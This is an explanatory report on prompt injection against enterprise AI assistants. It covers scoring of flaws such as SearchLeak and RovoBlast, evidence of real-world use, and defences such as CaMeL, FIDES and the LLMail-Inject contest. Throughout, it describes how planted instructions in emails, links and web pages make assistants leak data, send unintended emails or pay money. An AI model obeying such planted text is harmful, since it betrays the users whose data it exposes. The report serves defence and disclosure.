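Replacing a secret or deleting an agent also fixes only that one case, and AppOmni notes that customers may have built equally powerful agents of their own. It recommends reviewing every new agent before it goes live and removing agents that nobody uses. In August 2026, ServiceNow fixed another critical access-control flaw that could have let someone without a login create or change data, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18886* (2026). The public description does not mention an agent, so this flaw may be unrelated to the earlier ones, but it shows that the basic checks still need attention.

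Standards for the harder questions are at an early stage. Booth and colleagues propose to adapt existing ones, such as OAuth, which lets a user grant a program limited access without handing over a password. They also want to link each agent's actions to the person who authorised them and to track where the agent's information came from. A platform would need that tracking before it could apply the rule that David C recommends. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that their concept paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since published a summary and reviews further comments as they arrive, according to the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".

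## How serious are these flaws, and have criminals used them?

Vendors and researchers called several of these flaws critical. That is a judgement of what an attacker could do, which an analyst can make before any attacker has tried. There is much less evidence on whether criminals have used the flaws.

### Why SearchLeak has two scores

Microsoft rated SearchLeak, the one-click flaw in Copilot's search page, as critical on its own severity scale but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which is medium. Critical CVSS scores start at 9.0. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw* (2026) reported a score of 7.5, or high, in the US National Vulnerability Database, which the standards institute NIST runs.

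An analyst calculates a CVSS base score by choosing a value for each of eight factors. Microsoft's score and the database's score use the same values for seven of them.

| Factor | What the analyst judges | Value for SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must be to the system | Network, so the attacker can be anywhere |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low |
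| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None |
| User interaction | Whether another person must do something | Required (Microsoft) or none (the database) |
| Scope | Whether the damage reaches systems under separate control | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | How much secret data the attacker can read | High |
| Integrity | How much data the attacker can alter | None |
| Availability | How far the attacker can disrupt the service | None |

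FIRST, the industry body that maintains CVSS, publishes a formula that gives each value a fixed weight. For SearchLeak, the loss of confidentiality adds 3.595 points. The first four factors together add 3.887 points if the attack needs no action from the victim and 2.835 if it does. The totals are 7.482 and 6.430, which the formula rounds up to 7.5 and 6.5.

Microsoft's value is correct because the victim had to click a link. The database's analysts probably did not know that. They added their score on 8 June 2026, according to CVEFeed's change log, a week before Varonis explained the attack, and Microsoft's one-sentence description did not mention a click. Analysts make such guesses about other flaws too. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2026), one analyst cites a "lack of available Information" as the reason for departing from the value supplied with a flaw.

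The Next Web disputed that the scores differed and reported that the database also showed 6.5. The change log contains both scores, so The Next Web may have seen the one Microsoft submitted.

The extra point could matter to a company that installs patches in order of severity. It mattered little here, because Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it was publishing the CVE only for transparency.

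### What the score leaves out

CVSS has only three levels for confidentiality (none, low and high), so SearchLeak's score is 6.5 whichever employee clicks the link. The data an attacker could read, however, depended on the victim's account. Anna from the earlier example might expose the cleaning contract and some lunch invitations, while the finance director might expose the name of a company the firm plans to buy.

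CVSS lets a company adjust a score for its own circumstances. Under the same formula, SearchLeak's score would rise to 8.3 on a system where secrecy is especially important and fall to 4.7 where it matters little. But the adjusted score applies to the whole system, so it would be the same for Anna and the finance director, who both use Copilot. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) advises limiting the data that AI tools can reach, which would reduce the possible damage without changing the published score.

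The score also doesn't depend on how many organisations use the product or how often the model obeys a planted instruction. An analyst can rate an attack's complexity only as low or high, which is a crude way to describe something so unpredictable.

### What "no known exploitation" is worth

Microsoft's advisory lists SearchLeak as not exploited, and the US cyber security agency CISA recorded the same in its assessment. Most vendors in the earlier cases made similar statements.

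These statements have some value because a vendor that knows how an attack works can search its records for traces of it. Microsoft, for instance, could have looked for Copilot pages that requested suspicious addresses through Bing. But such a search depends on the records the vendor kept, and it may miss an attacker who used a different method. Vendors also seldom explain what they checked.

A more basic difficulty is that an injected request can look just like a genuine one in the logs. Suppose Anna's assistant logs her account, the time and the search. If a planted instruction makes the assistant search her mailbox, the entry will show her account and a search of emails she is allowed to read, just as it would if she had asked the question herself.

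To tell them apart, an investigator would need the text the model received, including the email containing the instruction, and a way to link that text to the search. A company may be reluctant to keep all this, since the log would become a second store of its confidential documents. Even with these records, the investigator might overlook an email like EchoLeak's, which read like an ordinary office request.

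Automated indicators of exploitation can miss attacks or raise false alarms. EPSS, a widely used system, put the chance that SearchLeak would be exploited in the following 30 days at about 0.5%. However, EPSS estimates the probability that someone will observe exploitation, so attacks that nobody notices don't count. CVEFeed reported that a public exploit for SearchLeak was available on GitHub, but the repository it listed was an archive of Chinese technology newsletters.

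### Injections on the open web

Some people outside research plant instructions for AI systems. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search through Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers first looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, but many of the matches were articles about the subject. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and checked the results by hand.

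Most of the real injections were fairly tame. Some website owners played pranks on AI assistants, while others wanted assistants to recommend their business or avoid the site. Google found only a small number that aimed to steal data, and the example it gave looked like a website author's experiment. Google did not find significant use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. A few pages contained instructions for an assistant to delete the user's files, but Google thought these were unlikely to work.

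The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase may be from a very low base.

Google scanned public pages in Common Crawl, but the attacks on Copilot and Gemini Enterprise could arrive in emails and shared documents. Google also began with well-known phrases, so it could have missed an instruction worded as a normal request. The results are good evidence that crude injections are common on public websites, but weak evidence about what is in company mailboxes.

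Later reports describe clearer criminal aims. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Neither finding shows that a company lost internal data this way.

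Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese cloud provider, also used the technique. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that the company had sent AI agents prompts to get the agents' operating instructions and data from the computers they ran on. Alibaba Cloud called this an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop. The company is an established business, not a criminal gang, but an agent that complied would still have handed over data its user had not agreed to share.

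### What incident responders have seen

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws partly on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which helps companies after a break-in and so has a better view of successful attacks than anyone scanning the web. The group found that attackers were targeting the software around leading models by hiding malicious code in components that companies install. They had made no breakthrough in defeating the security of the models themselves.

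In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised several open-source projects, including LiteLLM, which developers use to connect their applications to different models. The group planted a program that stole passwords and access keys, then profited from the stolen credentials through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs. Mandiant worked on many incidents linked to the campaign. The report's discussion of attacks on AI systems mentions prompt injection only as one way attackers could steal carelessly handled credentials.

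Google Cloud, drawing on Mandiant's experience, attributes the most pressing problems to "basic implementation flaws and missing IT hygiene" and says novel attacks specific to AI are rarely the cause.

Criminals want what these platforms contain. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, Google's analysts reported in September that extortion gangs had stolen companies' models, prompts and source code and threatened to publish them. The victims included healthcare and pharmaceutical companies.

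### The Salesloft Drift theft

The best-documented criminal theft through an enterprise chatbot happened in August 2025 and involved no prompt injection. The chatbot was Drift, an AI agent that chats with visitors to a company's website. Its owner, Salesloft, makes software for sales teams. Customers could connect Drift to their Salesforce database through OAuth. Drift held a token for each connection, and anyone who obtained the token could use that connection.

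Intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to a client alert from the law firm McDermott, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the case, reports that the thieves used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce databases. The data included customer accounts, sales opportunities and support cases.

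The thieves then searched the stolen data for passwords and access keys to other services, which Larsen and colleagues think was their main purpose. Support cases can contain passwords because people sometimes paste them in when asking for technical help. A company could therefore face further break-ins even after it had cut Drift off from Salesforce, and Google advised those affected to search their own records for secrets and replace any they found.

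Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all the Drift tokens on 20 August. In its first account, on 26 August, Google repeated Salesloft's belief that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Two days later, it reported that the thieves had also used Drift's email connection on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

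Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* described hundreds of Salesforce customers as compromised. The figure of 700 is probably the number of organisations whose data the thieves could reach. Larsen and colleagues confirm that the thieves took data from many of these organisations, but do not give a number.

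The stolen tokens gave the thieves Drift's access to each customer's data, so they did not have to deceive its language model. Even a model that ignored every planted instruction would not have prevented the theft. Nobody would have been warned by a CVSS score either, since CVSS rates vulnerabilities in products and a stolen token isn't one.

The theft also left much better evidence than an injection would. The thieves deleted their export jobs, but the logs survived, and investigators could search them for unfamiliar network addresses and unusual queries from the Drift account. In the Copilot attacks, by contrast, the requests would have come from the victim's own browser or from Microsoft's servers.

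### Rare, or rarely noticed?

One reading of this record is that prompt injection against enterprise platforms is still mainly something researchers do, because criminals have easier options. The Drift thieves could reach hundreds of companies with one set of stolen tokens, whereas someone using EchoLeak would have had to email individual employees and wait for each to ask Copilot a suitable question. Google's researchers similarly said that attackers used to regard indirect injection as exotic and difficult, and that even a deceived AI system often failed to carry out the malicious action reliably.

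Alternatively, investigators may be missing injections that do happen. The logging problem makes this plausible. Also, a company that never suspects its assistant will not ask anyone to examine it, so incident responders mostly see break-ins that somebody has already noticed.

Poor detection can hide espionage better than extortion, though. An extortion gang has to tell its victims that it has their data, which gives them a strong reason to find out how it got in. If gangs were regularly using injection, at least some of the victims' investigations should have led back to an assistant. Widespread criminal use therefore seems unlikely so far. But spies don't need to announce their thefts, so the absence of reports does little to rule out a few thefts from carefully chosen companies.

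Google expects indirect injection to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI systems can now do more for whoever controls them and attackers are using their own agents to cut the cost of each attempt.

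## How well do the defences work?

A company can defend its platform against prompt injection at several points between a user's question and the answer. Filters and markings are meant to stop the model from following planted instructions. Narrower permissions, limits on output, human confirmation and monitoring reduce the harm if the model follows them anyway.

### Before the model reads the text

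The filter for injected instructions that needs the least computing power is a classifier, a program trained on examples of attacks and harmless messages. Other filters use a second language model to check the text, or monitor the main model's internal activity for signs that it has drifted from the user's task.

Filters stop many crude attacks, but the email used in the EchoLeak attack got past Microsoft's filters. David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. In adaptive tests, where attackers know the defence and adjust to it, they have beaten many published filters.

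Filters also block some harmless text. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of emails, an employee who receives 100 a day will have five that the assistant can't read. Loosening the filter reduces these errors but lets more attacks through.

The platform can also mark outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. Marking adds little overhead and withholds nothing from the user. However, it works only if the model uses the marks, and Ye and colleagues found that models rely largely on how a passage sounds.

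### A contest against an email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that tested these defences. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people submitted 461,640 emails to a simulated assistant. For an attack to succeed, the assistant had to retrieve the email, and the email had to get past the defence and make the model send a particular message to a particular address. In one version, the message had to include a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox, so a successful attack stole a small amount of data.

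Contestants knew how the defences worked, and after each attempt the organisers' system showed them which steps had succeeded. Real attackers rarely have this information. But contestants could not see the assistant's answers or its system prompt.

Fewer than 1% of the roughly 371,000 emails in the main phase succeeded. About 24,400 made the model carry out the whole action, but the filters caught about seven in eight of those (21,400). Because some teams sent thousands of emails and others only a few, the organisers also counted how many teams eventually won. The middle column of the table covers the data-theft version with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and the last column averages all versions in the main phase.

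| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average attempts before a team's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Marking of outside text | 53% | Not given |
| Monitor of the model's internal activity | 44% | 159 |
| Second model as judge | 32% | 506 |
| All of these together | 17% | Not given |

Several of the organisers worked at Microsoft, which sold the classifier, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. They later tested every defence on all the main-phase emails that had made the model act. Two versions of the classifier caught 60% and 68% of them. The defence that used a second model caught 99.4%, and the best combinations of defences caught 99.8%. But a second model costs much more to run, because it has to read everything the assistant reads.

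When the assistant ran on Phi-3, a smaller open model, and had many emails to read, almost no attacks succeeded against marked text. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the complicated formatting stopped the model from processing the emails properly, which would also have made it of little use to honest users.

The organisers strengthened the defences for a second phase, and nobody beat the full combination protecting GPT-4o-mini. They changed several defences at once, so the result does not show which change helped. They also left the data-theft version out of the second phase.

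### After the model has followed the text

Narrower permissions reduce what a deceived model can reach. If Anna's assistant can open only this year's contracts, a planted email cannot make it leak older ones, but Anna cannot ask it about them either. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly advises users of the company's browser agent to keep the agent logged out of sites it does not need, and to give it a specific task rather than tell it to read their email and do whatever is necessary.

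Restricting what an answer may display or fetch blocks routes by which data can leave, but it also removes some pictures and working links. Researchers got around Copilot's restrictions through Microsoft's own services. Even perfect restrictions would not stop a planted instruction from making a summary misleading.

An agent can ask the user before taking actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase, which can stop a harmful action if the user reads the request carefully. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and frequent requests also make the agent much less convenient. They suggest that software could help by tracing which data led to a proposed action. A user might quickly approve an email to an unfamiliar address, but would probably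 hesitate if the request showed that the address came from a stranger's message. Confirmation doesn't prevent leaks that happen when the chat window loads an image, because images load without the user's approval.

Monitoring is the last defence and may only reveal a theft that has already happened. It can still give early warning, because attackers usually need to refine an attack. In the contest, even teams facing the weakest filter made 89 attempts on average before succeeding. David C recommends looking for failed tool calls as a sign that someone is refining an attack. But an attacker who can buy the same product may be able to practise on their own account, where the target company can't see the attempts. Monitoring also depends on detailed logs, which a company may be reluctant to keep.

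### Designs that expect the model to be deceived

Some researchers try to make the whole system safe even when the model is not. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this rule to some degree, and each limits what the agent can do.

The strictest design lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions without seeing the results. A shop's chatbot built this way could send customers a link to their last order without being influenced by text hidden in the order, but it could not discuss the order.

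A more flexible agent makes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email only the boss. An attacker who plants a calendar entry cannot add a recipient, but can change the contents of the email.

When there are many documents, a separate copy of the model can read each one and return only a restricted answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. A hostile document can still be misclassified as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the others are read. Another design protects against hostile users. The platform turns a customer's request for a car quote into a database query, then removes the customer's words from the context before the model writes its reply, which also removes any attempt to talk the model into a discount.

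The last two designs divide the work between two models. Willison proposed the basic version in 2023, and CaMeL, by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, develops it further. Suppose Anna asks her assistant to summarise the cleaning firm's latest email and send the summary to her manager. The planning model receives only Anna's request and writes a short program that fetches the email, has it summarised and sends the result to the manager. A second, quarantined model reads the email and writes the summary, but it has no tools.

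If the email contains an instruction to forward a contract, the instruction may influence the quarantined model, but the program has no step that forwards contracts. The planning model is unaffected because it never receives the email. The quarantined model can still produce a misleading summary.

CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, the software that runs the program checks this history against a security policy before every tool call. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone not authorised to read it. The check matters when planted text cannot change the plan but can change a detail in it, such as a recipient's address or a file name.

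Microsoft's FIDES uses similar tracking but lets the agent plan as it goes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how it labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it under a name and gives the planning model only that name. The model can pass the stored text to another tool without reading it. If the model reads the text, its whole context becomes untrusted, and ordinary software blocks any action that the policy forbids in that state.

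Many tasks depend on what the text says, though. If Anna asks her assistant to check her emails for a meeting request and add the meeting to her calendar, the planning model has to know whether there is one. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer yes or no, which leaves an attacker very little room to pass on an instruction. The quarantined model then extracts the date and time, which go to the calendar without the planning model seeing them.

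### What these designs stop and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack, with planted instructions that try to divert the agent. An ordinary agent using GPT-4o followed 152 of the planted instructions. FIDES followed 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks on the full system, but the researchers checked them by hand and judged that none was a real breach.

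The policy checks also reduced the ordinary agent's count to zero. FIDES' main advantage was that, with the checks on, it completed a larger share of tasks when there was no attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

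Averaged over the four types of task, the unprotected agent completed about 84% of its tasks and FIDES about 50%. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

The zero result depends on the data being labelled correctly. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used. A company cannot do this because it does not know in advance where an attack will arrive. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into an internal document and the platform labels the document as trusted, the policy will not protect against any attack in that text.

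Reports of CaMeL's task performance differ widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes it as comparable to that of other systems. In the tests for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the SecureClaw system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 37.5% of banking tasks with its policies on, about half as many as a rival design. The last two papers both propose competitors to CaMeL, and the SecureClaw tests had to use an adapted version of it. Still, their low figures are consistent with the results for Microsoft's ordinary agent when its checks were on.

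According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's policy rules are local in time, so a company would have trouble using them to express a requirement about a whole sequence of actions.

Protection can also fail when agents pass text to one another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected several agents that each used CaMeL and found that text one agent had treated as untrusted could reach the next agent as part of its instructions. Their remedy keeps instructions and untrusted data in separate channels between agents. Across their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. They ran these tests without security policies, so the results concern only whether an attacker could change the agents' plans. The separate channels made the agents somewhat less useful, but the loss was modest for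 the strongest models.

### How resistant are the models themselves?

Vendors also train models to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI built an automated attacker that learns from its failed attacks on the company's browser agent, and OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that work. In one test, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email misled it into sending the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

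*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may be mostly variations on one, and a model can learn to refuse that one without getting much better at refusing others.

The system cards that vendors published in 2026 generally show improvement. TechRepublic, VentureBeat, The Decoder and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reported most of the following figures for indirect injection.

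| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding tasks | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser tasks | 0% in 129 scenarios |
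| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 2.0% within 15 attempts |

The tests differ, so these figures cannot be used to rank the models. Results also depend heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting but failed against most within 200 attempts in the other, where extra safeguards reduced the rate only from 78.6% to 57.1%. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages measure attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach at a real company.

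Opus 5's record of zero failures in 129 scenarios is impressive, but a true failure rate of about 2% could still produce that result, even if the scenarios were a fair sample of what attackers try. Standard tests can also make a model look safer than it is. In earlier benchmarks, at most 0.2% of attacks on agents using GPT-5 succeeded, but when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from their contest, 22.8% succeeded, even though nobody had adapted them to GPT-5. That model is now old, but a newer one could have the same gap between its benchmark score and its resistance to inventive attackers.

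Independent tests support the view that attacks still succeed at a low rate. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a Gray Swan contest with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on realistic company tasks, records successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and designed the benchmark to find them.

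### What a 1% failure rate means over 100 attempts

A low success rate per attempt can mislead because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Under the same assumptions, the chance is 19% at GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21% and 95% at GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%.

Real attempts are seldom independent, as the Opus 4.6 figures show. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost always have succeeded, yet in more than a fifth of cases none did. Some situations were probably much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts on the hard ones kept failing. Similarly, sending 100 copies of an email that the model reliably ignores is closer to making one attempt than 100. The calculation exaggerates the danger in such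 cases because it assumes that attempts are independent.

This estimate can also understate the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first, and most winners of the email contest improved their attacks over many rounds. But defenders can also adapt by blocking a sender after several suspicious messages. An email counts as an attempt only if the assistant retrieves it, so 100 emails to Anna may be only a few attempts on the model.

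The 63% figure therefore shows how small chances add up, but it is a poor forecast for any particular company. To make one, a company would need to test its own platform with varied attacks and record how often at least one succeeds within a realistic number of tries.

### Can injection be solved?

In December 2025, David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He advised organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider not using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also warned that prompt injection could follow the same pattern as SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s but peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

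Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It expects to keep finding and fixing attacks, and hopes people will eventually trust an agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. The admission is somewhat more credible because OpenAI sells agents and would benefit from saying the opposite.

Opus 5's browser results are the best evidence for optimism, and The Decoder suggested that the model may have solved injection in browsers. If resistance keeps improving, successful attacks could become so rare and expensive that criminals choose other methods, as they mostly seem to do already. Companies can accept some risk without perfect security, as they already do with employees who fall for scams. But a scammed employee usually affects one account, whereas an attack that works on a model may work against every company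 using it until the vendor responds.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues believe that carefully designed architectural controls can keep a system secure even if its model remains vulnerable. However, they think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while it depends on the current kind of language model. David C also recommends safeguards outside the model and cites their work, so the two sources agree on more than their conclusions suggest.

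The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a company is willing to give up. For a narrow job, such as sorting invoices or answering questions about orders, a restricted design can make the remaining risk small without losing much functionality. The evidence for this is weaker for an assistant like Copilot, which people buy because it can read almost anything and help with almost any task. The strict versions of FIDES and CaMeL left many tasks unfinished, though the FIDES tests used models that are now well out of date. Results from Microsoft and from Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that better models lose less functionality under such restrictions.

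Better planning will not recover all of the lost tasks. In some of the banking tests, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as making a payment, and FIDES refused because the file was untrusted. A more capable model should get the same refusal, because the policy exists to stop agents from following instructions in untrusted files. A company that wants to allow such payments has to decide which files to trust or have someone check the payments.

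## What happens after a researcher reports a flaw?

No defence stops every injection, so vendors depend partly on outsiders to report the ones that get through. Vendors and researchers usually handle these reports in private, but two reports about Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, left a fairly full public record in 2026. Rovo answers questions using a company's data in Atlassian products such as Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which holds internal documents, and it can also search connected services from other companies. Varonis reported one flaw, RovoBlast, which Atlassian fixed. PromptArmor reported another and published its findings while the flaw was, by its account, still unfixed.

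### From report to publication

RovoBlast resembled SearchLeak. A link to a genuine Atlassian address could put text into Rovo's chat, and Rovo treated the text as the signed-in user's own request. One click could make Rovo collect internal data and send it to an outside server. According to Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), nothing warned the user that the request had come from a link.

A researcher who finds a flaw first needs somewhere to report it. The researchers who got into McHire had to email people at random, but Atlassian's *Report A Vulnerability* gives two options, a bug bounty run through the company Bugcrowd or a ticket to the support team. Atlassian asks for the flaw's possible impact, the steps to reproduce it and any code needed. It does not respond to bulk reports from automated scanners.

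Varonis reported the flaw through the bug bounty program on 4 November 2025, according to the Bugcrowd record, loacker's *One-Click Data Exfiltration*. The report then went through triage, in which someone checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is. Triage lasted until 6 January 2026, when the report received the second-highest of Bugcrowd's five priority levels and a $6,000 reward.

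The severity rating sets the target date for the fix. For services that Atlassian runs itself, Atlassian's *Security Bug Fix Policy* allows 10 days for a critical flaw, 28 for a high one, 84 for a medium one and 175 for a low one. These periods start once Atlassian verifies the flaw, so the nine weeks that Varonis waited for triage probably did not count.

Atlassian deployed the fix on 8 July, 183 days after triage. It has not published its own severity rating for RovoBlast. It had probably verified the flaw by the time of the reward, and if so, it missed even the target for low-severity flaws. If it rated the flaw high, which would match Bugcrowd's priority, the fix took more than six times as long as the target.

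The severity of a prompt injection is hard to rate. Atlassian's *Severity Levels for Security Issues* lists the need for user privileges as a reason for a medium rating. An attacker using RovoBlast needed no account, but the attack worked only through a user's account. A reviewer could reasonably rate it high or medium, and the choice changes the target time for a fix by eight weeks.

Atlassian fixed the flaw on its own servers, so that links of this kind could no longer make Rovo automatically run an outsider's instructions. The reporter then tested the fix and confirmed that it worked. Retesting is worthwhile because a vendor may block the exact example it received but miss a close variant.

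The vendor also has to decide whether the flaw gets a CVE, and the finder usually wants public credit. Atlassian allows publication through its bounty programme once the fix is live, but not if the report contains information about a customer's data. The RovoBlast record became public in July, and Atlassian's five-word summary described the flaw as an information disclosure vulnerability. Almost everything else customers know about it comes from Varonis, which found the flaw and presented a fuller account in August at DEF CON, a large hacker conference.

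### The report that stalled

On 23 May 2026, while RovoBlast was still open, PromptArmor told Atlassian that instructions hidden in material Rovo reads could make it send internal data to an outsider. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* does not mention Bugcrowd, so the firm seems to have reported the problem directly. Atlassian thanked the firm two days later and assigned a case number. PromptArmor followed up on 4 June and 29 July but says it received no further reply. It published on 5 August.

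| Step | Varonis's report | PromptArmor's report |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 4 November 2025 | 23 May 2026 |
| Vendor's assessment | 6 January 2026 | None made public |
| Fix | 8 July 2026 | None confirmed |
| First publication | July 2026, after the fix | 5 August 2026, with the flaw reportedly open |
| Time from report to fix or publication | 246 days to the fix | 74 days to publication |

The Hacker News compared the two cases on 8 August and found no update to PromptArmor's account. Atlassian has not publicly confirmed a fix since then, though it may have made one quietly, as vendors can with software on their own servers. If PromptArmor was right that Rovo was still vulnerable in August, the July repair evidently had not solved the problem.

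Two reports cannot show that the bounty programme works and direct reporting does not. PromptArmor published 74 days after reporting its flaw, which was still open. Varonis's flaw was also open 74 days after it was reported. The report had passed triage only 11 days earlier, and the fix was almost six months away.

The flaws also differed in how hard they were to fix. Atlassian could stop links from starting requests without changing much else about Rovo, but it could hardly stop Rovo from reading documents. Different staff may have handled the reports, and PromptArmor's report arrived while Atlassian was already working on a related problem.

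The reporting channel may still have mattered. By day 63 Varonis had an assessment and a payment, while PromptArmor had only a case number after 74 days. A bounty platform records each report's status, which probably makes a report harder to forget. Testing whether it also speeds up repairs would require many reports of similar flaws through both channels, which probably only Atlassian has.

### Why reports about AI are harder to handle

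A reviewer can fail to reproduce a real flaw because an injection may work only some of the time. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, a reviewer who tries it three times has about a 34% chance (0.7³) of never seeing it work, and may close a valid report.

Checking the repair is even harder. If a change to the model has only reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 5%, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time. The reviewer would need 59 attempts to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%. A good report therefore gives the number of attempts as well as the number of successes, and the retest should include dozens of attempts.

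The RovoBlast repair was easier to check because it changed how ordinary software handled a link. Varonis had found that one click was usually enough for the attack to work, so someone could test the repair by opening the link and checking whether Rovo ran the text. If a vendor instead trains its model to resist malicious instructions, no single test can show that the flaw is fixed.

The reviewer may also be testing a different system from the one the researcher used. A vendor can change a hosted assistant's model, system prompt or tools at any time, so an attack may stop working for reasons unrelated to security and could work again after the next update. Atlassian asks for a version number for flaws in installed products, but accepts a web address for cloud services. Screenshots and recordings help show that the researcher saw the leak, but Slack rejected PromptArmor's evidence in 2024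 even though it included a video.

#### Whose fault is it?

Many companies build their assistants on another company's model. The model maker can train the model to resist injections, while the application builder decides what data the model can reach and what its output can do. Each can plausibly refer a researcher to the other. The model maker may say the builder gave the model too much access, and the builder may say the model should have ignored the injected instruction.

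When a chatbot connects to outside services, a flaw can involve more companies. Varonis says that customers can connect more than 50 platforms to Atlassian's Rovo assistant, and Varonis's demonstrations included taking personal data from Microsoft's SharePoint. Microsoft's system had given the data to Rovo, which was allowed to have it. Only Atlassian could repair the link, but a SharePoint customer reading Microsoft's security advisories would have had no reason to look for the problem in Atlassian's product.

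A researcher who does not know where the fault lies can report it to both the application builder and the model maker, but the application builder should normally handle the report. It knows which customers are affected, and it can remove a tool or restrict the output without waiting for a better model. The model maker still needs to know if the same behaviour could put other companies' products at risk.

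#### When the vendor says it is intended

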